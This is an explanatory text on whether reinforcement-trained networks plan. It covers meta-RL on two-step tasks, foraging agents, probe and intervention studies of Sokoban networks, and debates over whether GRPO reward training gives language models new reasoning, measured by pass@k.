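Akam and several co-authors later changed the task. In *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*, the transitions also reverse from time to time, so that A comes to lead mostly to b. Averaged over the two arrangements, A and B are worth the same after a reward at a, so an agent using the four-row table has nothing to learn. A planner that keeps its model of the transitions up to date still does well.

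This is a better test, though it excludes only habits that ignore the current transitions. A learner that estimated both which stage gives reward and which way the transitions run could pass it with a fixed response to each of the four combinations. In some experiments, including one in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, a cue signals the reversals. If the same cues recur throughout training, a table of eight rows is enough, one for each pairing of a cue with a last outcome.

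### A network that adapts with its weights frozen

Freezing an artificial network's weights seems to be an easy way to stop new habits from forming during a test. Wang and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) did this in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*. They used a model-free method to train a recurrent network of 48 units on a two-step task for 10,000 episodes of 100 trials. At each step the network received its previous action and reward along with the current observation. They then froze the weights and ran 300 more episodes, in which the better stage still changed without warning. The network followed these changes, and its choices had the model-based pattern, as did those of seven other networks trained from different random starting points.

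The network could adapt because weights are not the only place where it can store what has happened. Training adjusts the weights, and they then stay the same from one trial to the next. The activations are the numbers that the network computes as it runs. In a recurrent network, some activations feed into the next step, so they can carry a record of recent events. One unit is enough to show how this works:

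h ← 0.8 · h + e

Here h is the activation, and e is +1 if the last trial favoured a (a reward at a or no reward at b) and −1 if it favoured b. The network chooses A when h is above 0 and B when it is below. Starting from 0, two rewards at a take h to 1 and then 1.8. An unrewarded visit to a lowers it to 0.44, so the network still chooses A. A second takes it to −0.65, and the network switches to B without any change in its weights, 0.8 and 1.

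Researchers call training such a network *meta-reinforcement learning* because a slow learning procedure that adjusts weights produces a fast one that runs in the activations. Animals may have a similar division. According to *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023), Hattori and colleagues found that an area of the prefrontal cortex relied on synaptic changes for learning across sessions and on ongoing activity for learning within a session.

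The one-unit network is also a reason to be cautious about the 2018 result. It switches after a rewarded rare transition and repeats after an unrewarded one, and the influence of each trial shrinks by a fifth with every later trial. It therefore resembles a planner even in the longer record, which distinguishes the four-row table from a planner. But it never computes where A or B would lead. The shortcut works because A usually leads to a, and this never changes. Wang and colleagues also kept the transition probabilities fixed in all their episodes.

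As further evidence, the researchers compared the network's reward prediction errors, the differences between the reward it expected and what it got, with those of a model-based algorithm. The model-based algorithm accounted for 89% of the variation in the network's errors, and a model-free algorithm explained no detectable part of the rest. However, the model-based algorithm also kept an estimate of which stage was better. A network that had learned how much reward to expect under each estimate could produce much the same errors without comparing the two options.

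An earlier paper from Wang's group, *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), had already noted that a model-free system with a suitable representation of its situation could show the same pattern, and that the network probably worked this way. *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?* (Ji-An and Mattar, 2022) still described it as unclear which learning algorithm emerges in such networks. The result shows that model-free training can produce a network that adapts quickly and uses the structure of its task, but not that the network plans.

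Another experiment in the 2016 paper shows that a fixed set of responses can produce behaviour that would look like thinking ahead in a person. The network had five pulls on a slot machine with eleven arms. One of the first ten arms paid 5 and the other nine paid 1. The eleventh paid at most 1, but the amount identified the best arm. A payment of 0.2, for example, meant arm 2. The trained network pulled the eleventh arm first, accepting an expected 0.55 instead of the 1.4 it could expect from any other arm, and then collected 5 on every remaining pull. A table with eleven rows would behave identically, with one row for the first pull and one for each of the ten possible payments.

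Some behaviour rules out stored responses to particular things. Wang and colleagues adapted a task that the psychologist Harry Harlow had given to monkeys. Two unfamiliar pictures appear together for six trials, and only one of them ever earns a reward. Then two new pictures replace them. The best networks learned to guess on the first trial and choose correctly from then on, even with pictures that had never appeared in training. A table of responses to individual pictures could not do this, so the networks must have learned something like "keep choosing a picture that earned a reward, and avoid one that didn't", which applies to any pair of pictures. Using such a rule is closer to symbolic reasoning than to planning. Only 14 of the 50 networks reached top performance, so reward training did not produce the rule reliably.

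### Foraging in a world too large to see

The two-step task has only a handful of situations, which makes it easy to imitate a planner. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) studies agents in a much richer environment called ForageWorld. Each episode takes place in a newly generated arena of 96 by 96 squares, and the agent sees only the 9 by 11 squares around it. It has to find cows to eat and lakes to drink from, sleep when tired and avoid predators. Cows run out where the agent has been eating, so it has to leave and come back later. The reward is 0.5 per step while health, food, water and energy are all above half, and it falls by 0.2 for each one that drops below half.

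The main agent was a recurrent network of 512 units, trained with a model-free method for 3 billion steps. In new arenas with its weights frozen, it first moved in widening loops around its starting point, rather like a desert ant searching for its nest. It then began to return to food patches by fairly direct routes. Simmons-Edler and colleagues analysed 7,978 decisions about which patch to revisit. The agents favoured patches they had visited recently and patches where they had seen many cows, and to a lesser extent avoided those where they had met predators. A network without recurrent memory did much worse and often got stuck in small loops.

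The researchers trained linear probes on the network's activations. The probes could recover the agent's position relative to its starting point, including its position 50 to 100 steps earlier or later. The researchers treat this as evidence of memory and planning that emerged without a world model.

The probe results come from agents trained on more than reward. The researchers also trained the network to output its own position at every step. When they removed this second training signal, the probes did no better than chance. The agents performed worse in large arenas, but their patterns of movement changed little. Much of the behaviour that looked like planning therefore did not depend on the position code that the probes had found.

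Even with the extra signal, a probe can predict an agent's future position without finding its plan. An agent near the eastern edge of the arena can hardly go further east, and these agents returned to their starting point from time to time. A probe that can read the current position can use these regularities to predict the future position better than an average would. Li and colleagues' conditions for a world model suggest a stricter comparison, in which the activations must predict the agent's later position better than its current position, heading and surroundings do. A still stronger test would be to change the part of the activity that encodes the destination and check whether the agent goes somewhere else.

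Simmons-Edler and colleagues report no interventions of this kind and no tests in which they devalued a food or closed a familiar route. Their experiments rule out a memorised path, because the arenas were new, and a purely reactive policy, because the agents needed memory. But the agents could still have been following a habit that uses memory, such as "when hungry, head for the last place with many cows, unless there were predators". An agent following that rule would show the same preferences among patches without comparing the results of going to each one.

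### What a behavioural test can exclude

A test can rule out a habit only if we specify what the habit responds to and what training has prepared it for. This is much easier with artificial agents, because researchers control their entire training history. They could train foragers in arenas where paths never close, then put a wall across a familiar route. They could also copy an agent mid-episode, including its activations, and run the copies with and without the wall. Any difference between the copies' routes would come from the wall and the agent's own randomness.

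Suppose the foragers immediately took the best remaining route in hundreds of such arenas. Stored responses to closed paths couldn't explain this, since the agents had never met one, but a general rule could, such as following the wall until the way is clear. The researchers would need arenas where following the wall leads to a dead end, and then others to rule out the next proposed rule. Each round the agents pass makes planning more plausible, because the remaining habits that could explain their behaviour have to be more elaborate. A network that solves more Sokoban puzzles when it gets extra computation before moving is also probably not just looking up a response.

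Failure is also informative, but it doesn't rule out planning. A forager that repeatedly walks into a wall isn't using a correct prediction of what the wall does. It may still be planning with a model that leaves out walls.

The planner and its best imitator in the two-step task differ most clearly in what they compute before choosing. Both estimate which stage gives reward, but only the planner also predicts which stage A leads to. If researchers could find that prediction in a network and change it from a to b without changing the reward estimate, a planner would reverse its choice.

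## Plans found inside networks trained only by reward

Researchers have found predictions of future moves inside networks that play Sokoban, and have altered those predictions to test whether the networks' behaviour changes to match. The networks started from random weights and learned only from reward, without example solutions, a search procedure, or a second training signal like the one that produced the foragers' position code.

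### A puzzle with pushes that nobody can undo

In Sokoban, the player must push every box on a walled grid onto a target. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond it is free. The player can't pull boxes, so it may be impossible to undo a bad push. On the small board below, blank squares are open and walls surround the board.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | | | |
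| 2 | player | box | | |
| 3 | | | wall | target |

The player can solve the puzzle in five steps. The player steps right twice, pushing the box to d2 and ending on c2. The player then goes up to c1, right to d1, and down, pushing the box onto the target.

The other obvious idea, pushing the box down first and then right along the bottom row, makes the puzzle unsolvable. Once the box is on b3, the wall at c3 stops it from moving right. The player can't push it left without standing inside that wall, or up without standing outside the board.

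In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) gave their agent 10 points for finishing a level, 1 for pushing a box onto a target and −1 for pushing one off. Each step also carried a reward of −0.01, and an attempt ended after 120 steps. With these rewards, the five-step solution earns 11 − 0.05 = 10.95, while an attempt that pushes the box down to b3 ends at −1.2. But pushing right and pushing down both earn −0.01 immediately. A player can tell them apart by looking ahead, or by having learned to recognise bad pushes by some other sign.

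The real levels had four boxes, which can block one another. Guez and colleagues trained the network on 900,000 levels and tested it on others, so it could not succeed by memorising solutions.

### Behaviour that suggested planning

Their best all-round network has three layers, and each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board. A layer updates a square's numbers using that square and its immediate neighbours, with the same weights everywhere. The three layers run in sequence three times before each move, and each round is called a tick. The numbers persist from one move to the next, so the network can continue a computation it began earlier. They trained the network with a form of the policy-gradient update, using its own value estimate as the baseline.

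Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They expected a planner to cope with new situations, learn from limited data and make good use of extra time. After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99% of new levels. Three competing networks with the structure of a planning method built in solved 84%, 57% and 56%. When the researchers trained on only 10,000 levels, the network's success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels, compared with 33.5 points for a smaller version. Raising the number of boxes from four to seven lowered the larger network's success rate by only 3.5 points.

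Making the player stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level improved the network's performance on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%, although the board had not changed. This is the most suggestive result, and it counts against a simple lookup. But the network might need several computation steps just to pass information across the board, and could then apply a learned rule of thumb without comparing routes.

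### Reading a route from the activations

Bush and colleagues trained a network of the same design for 250 million steps. They then looked inside it for evidence of each of their three conditions: that it forms plans, that it evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and that the plans influence its actions.

They began by guessing what a plan would look like. Since a move in Sokoban changes only nearby squares, they expected the network to store its plan square by square, and they chose two pieces of information to look for:

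- whether the player will step onto the square again and, if so, from which direction next time;
- whether the player will push a box off the square and, if so, in which direction next time.

Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. On the small board, the five-step solution gives "right" for pushes off b2 and c2, "down" for d2 and "never" for every other square. These values depend on what the player does during the rest of the level, so they aren't visible in the picture of the board.

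The researchers trained probes to read each value from the 32 numbers that a layer keeps for one square. Each probe had only 160 weights, so it had little capacity to work out a route by itself. They trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000, using a score on which a probe could not do well by always answering "never". The probes did far better than similar probes that read the raw board. Letting them also read the eight surrounding squares hardly helped, which suggests that the network stores the plan for each square at that square.

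When the researchers drew the probes' readings as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, often very early in the episode. The routes contained mistakes, more often in the player's path than in the boxes' paths, but the network usually corrected them later.

Bush and colleagues also held the player in place for five steps in 1,000 episodes, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the routes read by the probes became better predictions of what the network would later do. Among versions of the network saved during the first 50 million steps of training, those with more readable routes tended to gain more from extra time to compute.

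This doesn't show that the network uses the routes, because the readings could be a by-product while something else determines the moves. The raw board is also a weak comparison, because one square of the picture contains almost nothing about the rest of the board, whereas the network's numbers for that square can combine information from all of it. Bush and colleagues therefore ran interventions.

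### Writing a different route into the network

A trained probe has a vector for each value, which is the pattern it looks for in the 32 numbers. To make the network treat a square as having a particular value, Bush and colleagues added that vector to the square's activations:

g′ = g + w

Here g is the square's 32 numbers and w is the vector for the chosen value, such as "never" or "right".

The researchers designed 25 levels in which the player could reach the boxes by a short or a long route, then rotated and reflected them to make 200. They made another 200 levels in which a box could take a short or a long route to its target. Without intervention, the network took the short route. The researchers added the "never" vector along the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one, and counted the intervention as a success if the network solved the level by the long route.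 As a control, they repeated the procedure with random vectors of similar size.

| Layer changed | Player's route, probe vectors | Player's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Final | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The 98.8% success rate for redirecting the player is the most striking figure, but the 80.6% for boxes may be better evidence. Random vectors also diverted the player in over a quarter of cases, and their success rate varied widely, with a standard deviation of 38 percentage points in the final layer. Some presumably worked because any large disturbance along the short route can make the network avoid it. In the final layer, random vectors almost never made the network push a box along the long route, so most of the probe vectors'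 effect on boxes must come from what they represent. The evidence is weakest for box routes in the first layer, where the probe vectors outperformed random ones by only about 25 percentage points.

The added vectors marked a direction only at the start of the long route, so the network had to work out the rest. In the examples shown, the new route decoded by the probes then followed the long path. This suggests that the vectors did more than force the next move. The result is expected if the network chooses its moves using a stored plan, and hard to explain if the probe readings are a by-product.

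### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how such a network finds its routes. Their network had the same design and had trained for 2 billion steps. They could read its plans without probes. The network has 96 channels, 32 in each layer, and each channel holds one number for every square. In some channels, a high number on a square means that a box there will move right. Other channels do the same for the remaining directions or for the player's movements.

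They inspected every channel and identified 59 that store parts of a route. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The number of channels erased does not fully explain the difference, because erasing a random 37 of the route channels still reduced the share by 41.3%.

Taufeeque and colleagues also tried to change single moves. Editing the channels for box movements produced the intended move 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% when they used vectors from probes. For the player's own movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. Both are low partly because these channels matter only when the player isn't pushing a box. The researchers attribute the probes' lower scores to the probes also picking up channels that only correlate with the moves.

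The network builds a route from both ends. One set of weights raises the numbers for pushes next to boxes and targets. Other weights, called plan extension kernels, lengthen the route one square at a time, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so a route tends to continue straight until something blocks it. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which the same kernels pass back along the route. If two directions compete on a square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

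We can imitate this on the small board with much simpler arithmetic, following only two routes:

- right from b2, right from c2, down from d2;
- down from b2, right from b3, right from c3.

The second route is impossible because c3 is a wall, so we fix that route's last entry at −2. The entries for the first pushes of the box, right from b2 and down from b2, start at 1, as does the entry for the push down from d2 onto the target. All other entries start at 0. At each update, we add to every entry except the fixed one half the value of the entry before it on its route and half the value of the entry after it.

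| Update | Right from b2 | Right from c2 | Down from d2 | Down from b2 | Right from b3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0.75 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 2.50 | 3.50 | 2.50 | 0.25 | −1.63 |

At the first update, the part of the route that grows from the box meets the part that grows from the target at c2. Meanwhile the negative value from the wall reaches b3, and at the second update it begins to reduce the value of pushing down from b2. Another update would take that value below zero. The choice on b2 has become clear before the player has moved at all. (The real network keeps its values between −1 and 1, and the competition between directions would suppress the downward push sooner.)

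The simulated raven's bottle cap also acquired its value from what came after it, but the raven's values changed only when it made real trades, over dozens of trials. The Sokoban network passes values along a route within a few ticks, on a new board and with its weights fixed. This requires information about where each push leads. In the channel for pushing right, the weights that carry a value from b2 to c2 encode the fact that such a push moves a box one square to the right. These weights are therefore part of a world model, and the network uses them when it chooses. The world-model theorem could not establish that an agent uses its world model in this way.

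Taufeeque and colleagues tested the role of the negative values by making them positive. In one level, a route growing back from the target ran into a dead end. Negative values from the wall spread back along the route, and the network then found another one. When those values were made positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall. They repeated the test on moments from 512 levels when part of a plan was about to collapse next to a negative value. Making the value positive prevented the collapse in 85.1% of cases in channels that store more distant moves, and in 48.9% in channels that store moves for the next ten or so steps. They think the second figure is lower because negative values also have other uses in those channels.

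Their account also explained why the network, which had trained on boards of 10 by 10 squares including the outer walls, could solve zig-zag levels only up to 15 by 15. On larger boards, the values along a route faded before its two ends could meet. Multiplying the weights that maintain and extend routes by 1.2 let the network solve zig-zag levels up to 25 by 25. This repair depended on tracing the inner structure that produces an act, which Bugallo thought futile.

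### Does the network evaluate its plans?

Bush and colleagues offer the weakest support for the second condition, that the network evaluates its plans by predicting their consequences. Their evidence consists of examples from levels they designed by hand. In one, the network first planned to push a box down into a corridor and then along it to a target. That route was short, but the box would have sealed the corridor and kept the player from getting behind it. Over the following ticks, the network replaced the plan with a longer one that worked. In other examples, a wall appeared in the middle of a level and blocked an obvious route, and the network formed a new plan. This resembles the closed-path test for the foragers, and it matters because the network's training didn't include such walls. But selected examples can't show how often the network detects a flaw in its plan.

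Taufeeque and colleagues, who report measurements from many levels, found negative values that explain how the network rejects a route that runs into a wall. These values don't obviously explain the corridor example, where no wall stood in the box's way and the problem was where the player could stand. Taufeeque and colleagues describe their account as partial. They can't yet explain how the network decides when to switch between boxes, or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes the plan.

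They also found that the network does not choose routes by comparing their returns. The agent lost 0.1 reward per step, so a planner that calculated returns would prefer a box route of 7 squares to one of 13, all else equal. They placed both routes in the network's memory, each with two squares missing, and the network completed both and chose the longer one. When they left three squares missing from the long route and two from the short one, it chose the short one. The network normally prefers short routes because their two ends meet first, and a complete route suppresses the others. The half-finished routes were artificial, so this way of choosing probably works well in ordinary play.

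The network predicts where pushes would take a box, drops routes that fail, and acts on one that reaches a target. Whether this counts as evaluation depends on how strictly the term is defined. The network meets the three conditions in a modest form, but it does less than AlphaZero, which estimates how good each outcome is and compares the estimates. By Butlin's standard, the network arguably acts for reasons, although its search also runs backwards and its model covers only part of the game.

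### How far the finding extends

Taufeeque and colleagues found route channels, extension kernels and competition between directions in four more networks that they trained from different random weights. In the network they studied most closely, the competition was in place after 19 million steps, less than 1% of training. The result therefore looks dependable for this design and this game. Adrià Garriga-Alonso co-wrote both papers, so the two teams were not fully independent.

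Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave groups of language-model agents a trained network and its game, and asked them whether the network forms plans. They withheld the findings of Bush and colleagues and switched off internet access. They had divided those findings into 11 claims, and over three runs the agents' reports recovered 76% of the claims on average. The reports recovered 99% of the claims about probes, 64% of those about how plans develop and about 60% of those about interventions, but missed the finding that the network searches from both ends.

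This is a partial rediscovery and adds little as a replication, because the agents did not train a new network. The score counted agreement with the original findings, so it could not reveal an error in them. Du and Chung acknowledge that some of the language models may have learned about the findings during training. Stephen Chung also co-wrote the original paper.

In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues reported evidence of look-ahead inside the network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. But that network did not learn from reward alone. Its training adjusted its move probabilities towards the results of a tree search that engineers had written, much as MuZero's does. The network may have learned to look ahead by compressing what the search had worked out. The chess result is evidence that a network can look ahead without running a separate search, but the Sokoban result is better evidence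 that reward can produce this ability.

Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in versions of their Sokoban network with one tick per move and with nine, and in a ResNet, a common type of image-processing network that keeps no memory between moves. They also give preliminary probe results for Mini PacMan, a maze game in which the player collects food and avoids ghosts. These results make it less likely that planning depends on one arrangement of layers or on one game.

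However, all these networks apply the same weights across a grid, and they play games in which a move mostly affects neighbouring squares. Before training, such a network already has a place to store information about each square and a way to pass it to the next, so it can easily learn to extend a route by one square. When Guez and colleagues replaced the grid-shaped memory with an ordinary one, the network solved 74% of levels instead of 99% and gained nothing from extra thinking time.

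The engineers supplied a map but not a search procedure, so people who believe that planning needs built-in machinery can fairly point to the map. But networks with more planning structure built in did worse than the one that had to learn its own method. The Sokoban networks are therefore a good counterexample to the claim that engineers have to write the search procedure. They are weak evidence about what reward would produce in a network with no map or in a world that doesn't divide into squares, a question Bush and colleagues leave open.

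## Whether reward training gives language models new reasoning

A language model learns from a vast amount of human reasoning before reward training begins, so it is harder to tell what the reward added than it is with the Sokoban networks. Researchers mostly give a model many attempts at each problem, before and after reward training, and compare which problems it solves.

### Group-relative policy optimisation

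Most of these studies use *group-relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a form of the policy-gradient update introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). As on the six-square grid, the update works better with a baseline to subtract from each return. An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network to estimate that baseline. GRPO instead uses the average reward of a group of answers to the same question, as in the earlier example of eight answers to one problem. After subtracting this average, it also divides by the group's standard deviation, which turns each reward *r* into an *advantage*:

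A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

As before, the update makes answers with a positive score more probable and answers with a negative one less probable.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to whichever outcome is rare:

| Right answers out of eight | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
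| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

*Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a variant that keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer, because a group provides no training signal when all its answers get the same reward.

Developers often make several updates from one batch of answers. To keep the model from changing too much in the process, GRPO tracks ρ, the ratio of an answer's current probability to its probability when the model wrote it, and maximises the average of

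min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

The clip function keeps ρ within the two limits. If ε is 0.2, the reward no longer pushes a right answer's probability up once it is 20% higher than when the model wrote the answer, and no longer pushes a wrong answer's probability down once it is 20% lower. A separate penalty discourages the model from moving far from a reference copy.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

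In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek applied this procedure to DeepSeek-V3-Base, skipping the usual stage of training on demonstrations. They prompted the model to write out its reasoning before its answer. They rewarded it for correct final answers and for following this format, regardless of the content of the reasoning. At each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps.

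The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved during training from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%. Its responses also grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. While solving an equation with nested square roots, an intermediate version broke off, wrote "wait" three times, mentioned an "aha moment" and started again. The model's use of "wait" rose suddenly during training.

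The experiment shows that a strong base model can learn to produce long, self-correcting solutions without demonstrations at this stage or rewards for individual steps. Longer answers became common because they were more often right. The engineers also had some influence, since accuracy and length both jumped when they doubled the maximum length at step 8,200.

A language model can correct itself before any reward training, so self-correction in a trained model doesn't show that reward created the habit. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes a solution that a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote before reward training. The AIME problem asks how many of 900 residents own all four of certain items. The model's first attempt gives a negative number, so it writes that this is impossible and starts over. Its second attempt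 ends in the false equation 900 = 1,924, and its third gives the right answer, 73. The third attempt is right only by luck. The model adds four totals to 1,924 instead of 2,024, then writes 805 for a sum that should be 905, and the two errors cancel. Even so, the model already had the habit of noticing a contradiction and trying again, which reward could then strengthen.

### Counting successes over many attempts

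A single attempt can't show whether a model is unable to solve a problem or merely unlikely to. Yue and colleagues therefore use *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the score on a benchmark is the average over its problems. Researchers estimate it from a larger sample of answers. If one of four sampled answers is right, for instance, half of the possible pairs contain it, so the estimate of pass@2 is 50%.

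Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time. After reward training, it solves seven of them 90% of the time and never solves the other three.

| Attempts (*k*) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 63% |
| 8 | 34% | 70% |
| 23 | 69% | 70% |
| 24 | 71% | 70% |
| 100 | 99% | 70% |

The trained model is the better choice for a single answer. But the base model does better when both get 24 or more attempts, because it occasionally solves the three problems that the trained model can no longer solve.

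GRPO could cause such a loss without penalising a right answer. At a success rate of 5%, a group of eight attempts contains a right answer only 34% of the time, so about two thirds of the groups for that problem give no training signal. All ten problems share the same weights, so the updates that improve the other seven can make right answers to this one rarer. Its groups then contain fewer successes that could reverse the decline.

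### What Yue and colleagues found

Yue and colleagues compared models with up to 32 billion weights before and after RLVR, on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models usually led at *k* = 1 but lost their lead as *k* rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-weight base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at *k* = 128.

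They also followed one model through GRPO training and tested it on 821 competition problems that were not in its training set:

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After training, the model was nearly three times as likely to solve a problem in one attempt, but the share of problems it could solve in 256 attempts fell by about 5 percentage points. On the 2024 AIME, the base version of a similar model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base version had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that its starting model had not solved.

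Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model find solutions more efficiently but does not extend its reasoning beyond what the base model could already do. They think the cause is the enormous number of possible texts. A model can explore only by writing answers, and nearly all of its answers resemble the text it learned from. The few that differ are mostly nonsense and get no reward.

Their own figures are less uniform than this conclusion suggests. On MATH500, a set of 500 easier problems, the base model scored 96.2% at *k* = 256, and all six reward-training methods they compared scored slightly higher, between 96.4% and 97.4%. On the 821 harder problems, three of the six also scored slightly higher than the base model. These gaps amount to a handful of problems, so they are better read as ties than as gains, but they don't support the claim that base models always score higher when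 *k* is large.

Lucky guesses are another difficulty. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of getting a problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts, the most that Yue and colleagues used on this test. To deal with guessing, they removed problems that the model could sometimes answer without reasoning, then read the solutions to the hardest ones that remained. They found a valid solution from the base model for five of six problems, and from the trained model for four of six. That is a small sample, and the puzzle about the 900 residents shows how easily a reader can accept a flawed solution. The programming results show the same crossing and are stronger evidence, because a program can hardly pass a full set of tests by chance.

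They also measured how likely the trained model's solutions were under the base model, using *perplexity*, which is low when a model gives the tokens of a text a high probability on average. For two AIME problems, the solutions had low perplexity under the base model. However, averaging over tokens can hide a single step that the base model would almost never take. In a solution of 1,000 tokens, one token to which the base model gives a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%.

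### Longer training, borrowed solutions and combined skills

The 450 training steps in the table correspond to about 460,000 answers, less than a tenth of the number DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote in training. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training could take a model beyond what its base model can do. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), reports that Liu and colleagues found in 2025 that reward-trained models could produce solutions absent from the base model. Other researchers report that long and carefully controlled reward training can widen the range of problems a model solves. These findings conflict with the idea that the base model sets a strict limit, though whether a solution counts as absent again depends on how many of the base model's answers someone has checked.

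In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to push models past the limit. They gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem to find those it could barely solve and those it could not solve at all. A teacher model then wrote solutions to a few of these, about 20 in each round, and the student trained on them before GRPO resumed. After three rounds, average pass@256 on three mathematics benchmarks was 9.8 percentage points above that of the base models. Ordinary GRPO lowered it by 0.5 points.

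The ordinary GRPO result supports Yue and colleagues' finding in newer models, including Qwen3-8B. The 9.8-point gain shows that training can raise the base model's limit, but reward alone didn't raise it, because the teacher supplied solutions from outside, much as human text does during pretraining. The method also selected problems by difficulty, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the teacher.

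The best evidence that reward can produce something new comes from artificial tasks in which researchers control what the model has learned beforehand. Hu and colleagues describe experiments by Yuan's and Cheng's teams in which a model first learned basic skills separately. Reward training then taught it to combine them, including in ways unlike those in its training. When a model had instead learned from complete worked solutions, reward training did not generalise in this way. After reward training, the models' remaining mistakes were more often in the basic skills than in combining them.

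This helps explain why the evidence conflicts. A model that already has the parts of a solution can gain from trying them in new arrangements. If it lacks one of the parts, its attempts all fail, so GRPO gives it nothing to learn from.

### Sharper steps and longer solutions

Wang, Li and colleagues argued in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (February 2026) that a model can acquire new long solutions just by getting better at single steps. As in the earlier ten-step example, if each of *M* independent steps succeeds with probability *p*, they all succeed with probability p^M. Raising *p* from 50% to 90% therefore increases the success rate of a ten-step solution about 350-fold, from about 0.1% to about 35%.

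To test the argument, they invented tasks that couldn't have appeared in the models' training text. One is a code for moving forwards and backwards along a line. The letters a to g stand for the digits 0 to 6, and the numbers are in base 7. Forward "ad" means 3 steps forward, and back "ef" means 4 × 7 + 5 = 33 steps back. Together they make 30 steps back. Since 30 is 4 × 7 + 2, the answer is back "ec". The other tasks involve a simplified cipher machine, knitting instructions and a Rubik's cube.

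The researchers trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with GRPO for 100 steps, using only problems with a single operation. They then tested the models on problems that chained two to five operations. The trained models solved 22.6% of the test problems that a base model had failed in all 128 attempts at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about 60%. The product of a model's success rates on the separate steps predicted its success on whole problems well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

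These results count against one version of the claim that reward only selects among solutions a model already writes. The training contained no chained problems, so reward can't have made the models' occasional long solutions more frequent. It can only have strengthened single steps, which the models then chained together. However, the average reward started near zero, so the models may have learned partly to read the notation or present an answer, which may have made some long problems solvable.

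The training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some operations that they had previously done well, while the Qwen models lost much less. Wang and colleagues attribute such losses to the goal of maximising average reward, which can rise even when a model gets worse at some problems, as long as it improves enough on others. They explain the falling pass@k scores that Yue and colleagues found in the same way.

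### A new ability or a dispute about words?

Yue and colleagues could reply that the base model was already able to write the long solutions, but very rarely did. The two papers use different cut-offs for inability. Wang and colleagues call a problem impossible for a model that fails all 128 attempts, while Yue and colleagues allow up to 1,024 attempts on some benchmarks.

A model with a 50% chance of getting each step of a ten-step solution right will succeed once in 1,024 attempts on average. It has a 12% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts, so Wang and colleagues would usually class the problem as impossible for the base model and credit training with a new ability. The chance rises to 63% in 1,024 attempts, so Yue and colleagues would more often class the problem as one the base model could already solve. Both teams could accept all these probabilities and still disagree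 about whether the ability is new, so their dispute is partly about what "new" means.

Longer solutions make the generous cut-off less plausible. The success rate rises from about one in a million to 12% for a 20-step solution, and from about one in a trillion to 1.5% for a 40-step one.

A player who picks directions at random on the small Sokoban board finds the five-move solution on average once in 4⁵ = 1,024 attempts. The ten-step reasoner has the same success rate, but we wouldn't say the random player can already solve Sokoban. A base language model deserves more credit because its individual steps are far better than chance. A low pass@k score can therefore come from either nearly competent reasoning or blind search, and one has to look at the steps to know which.

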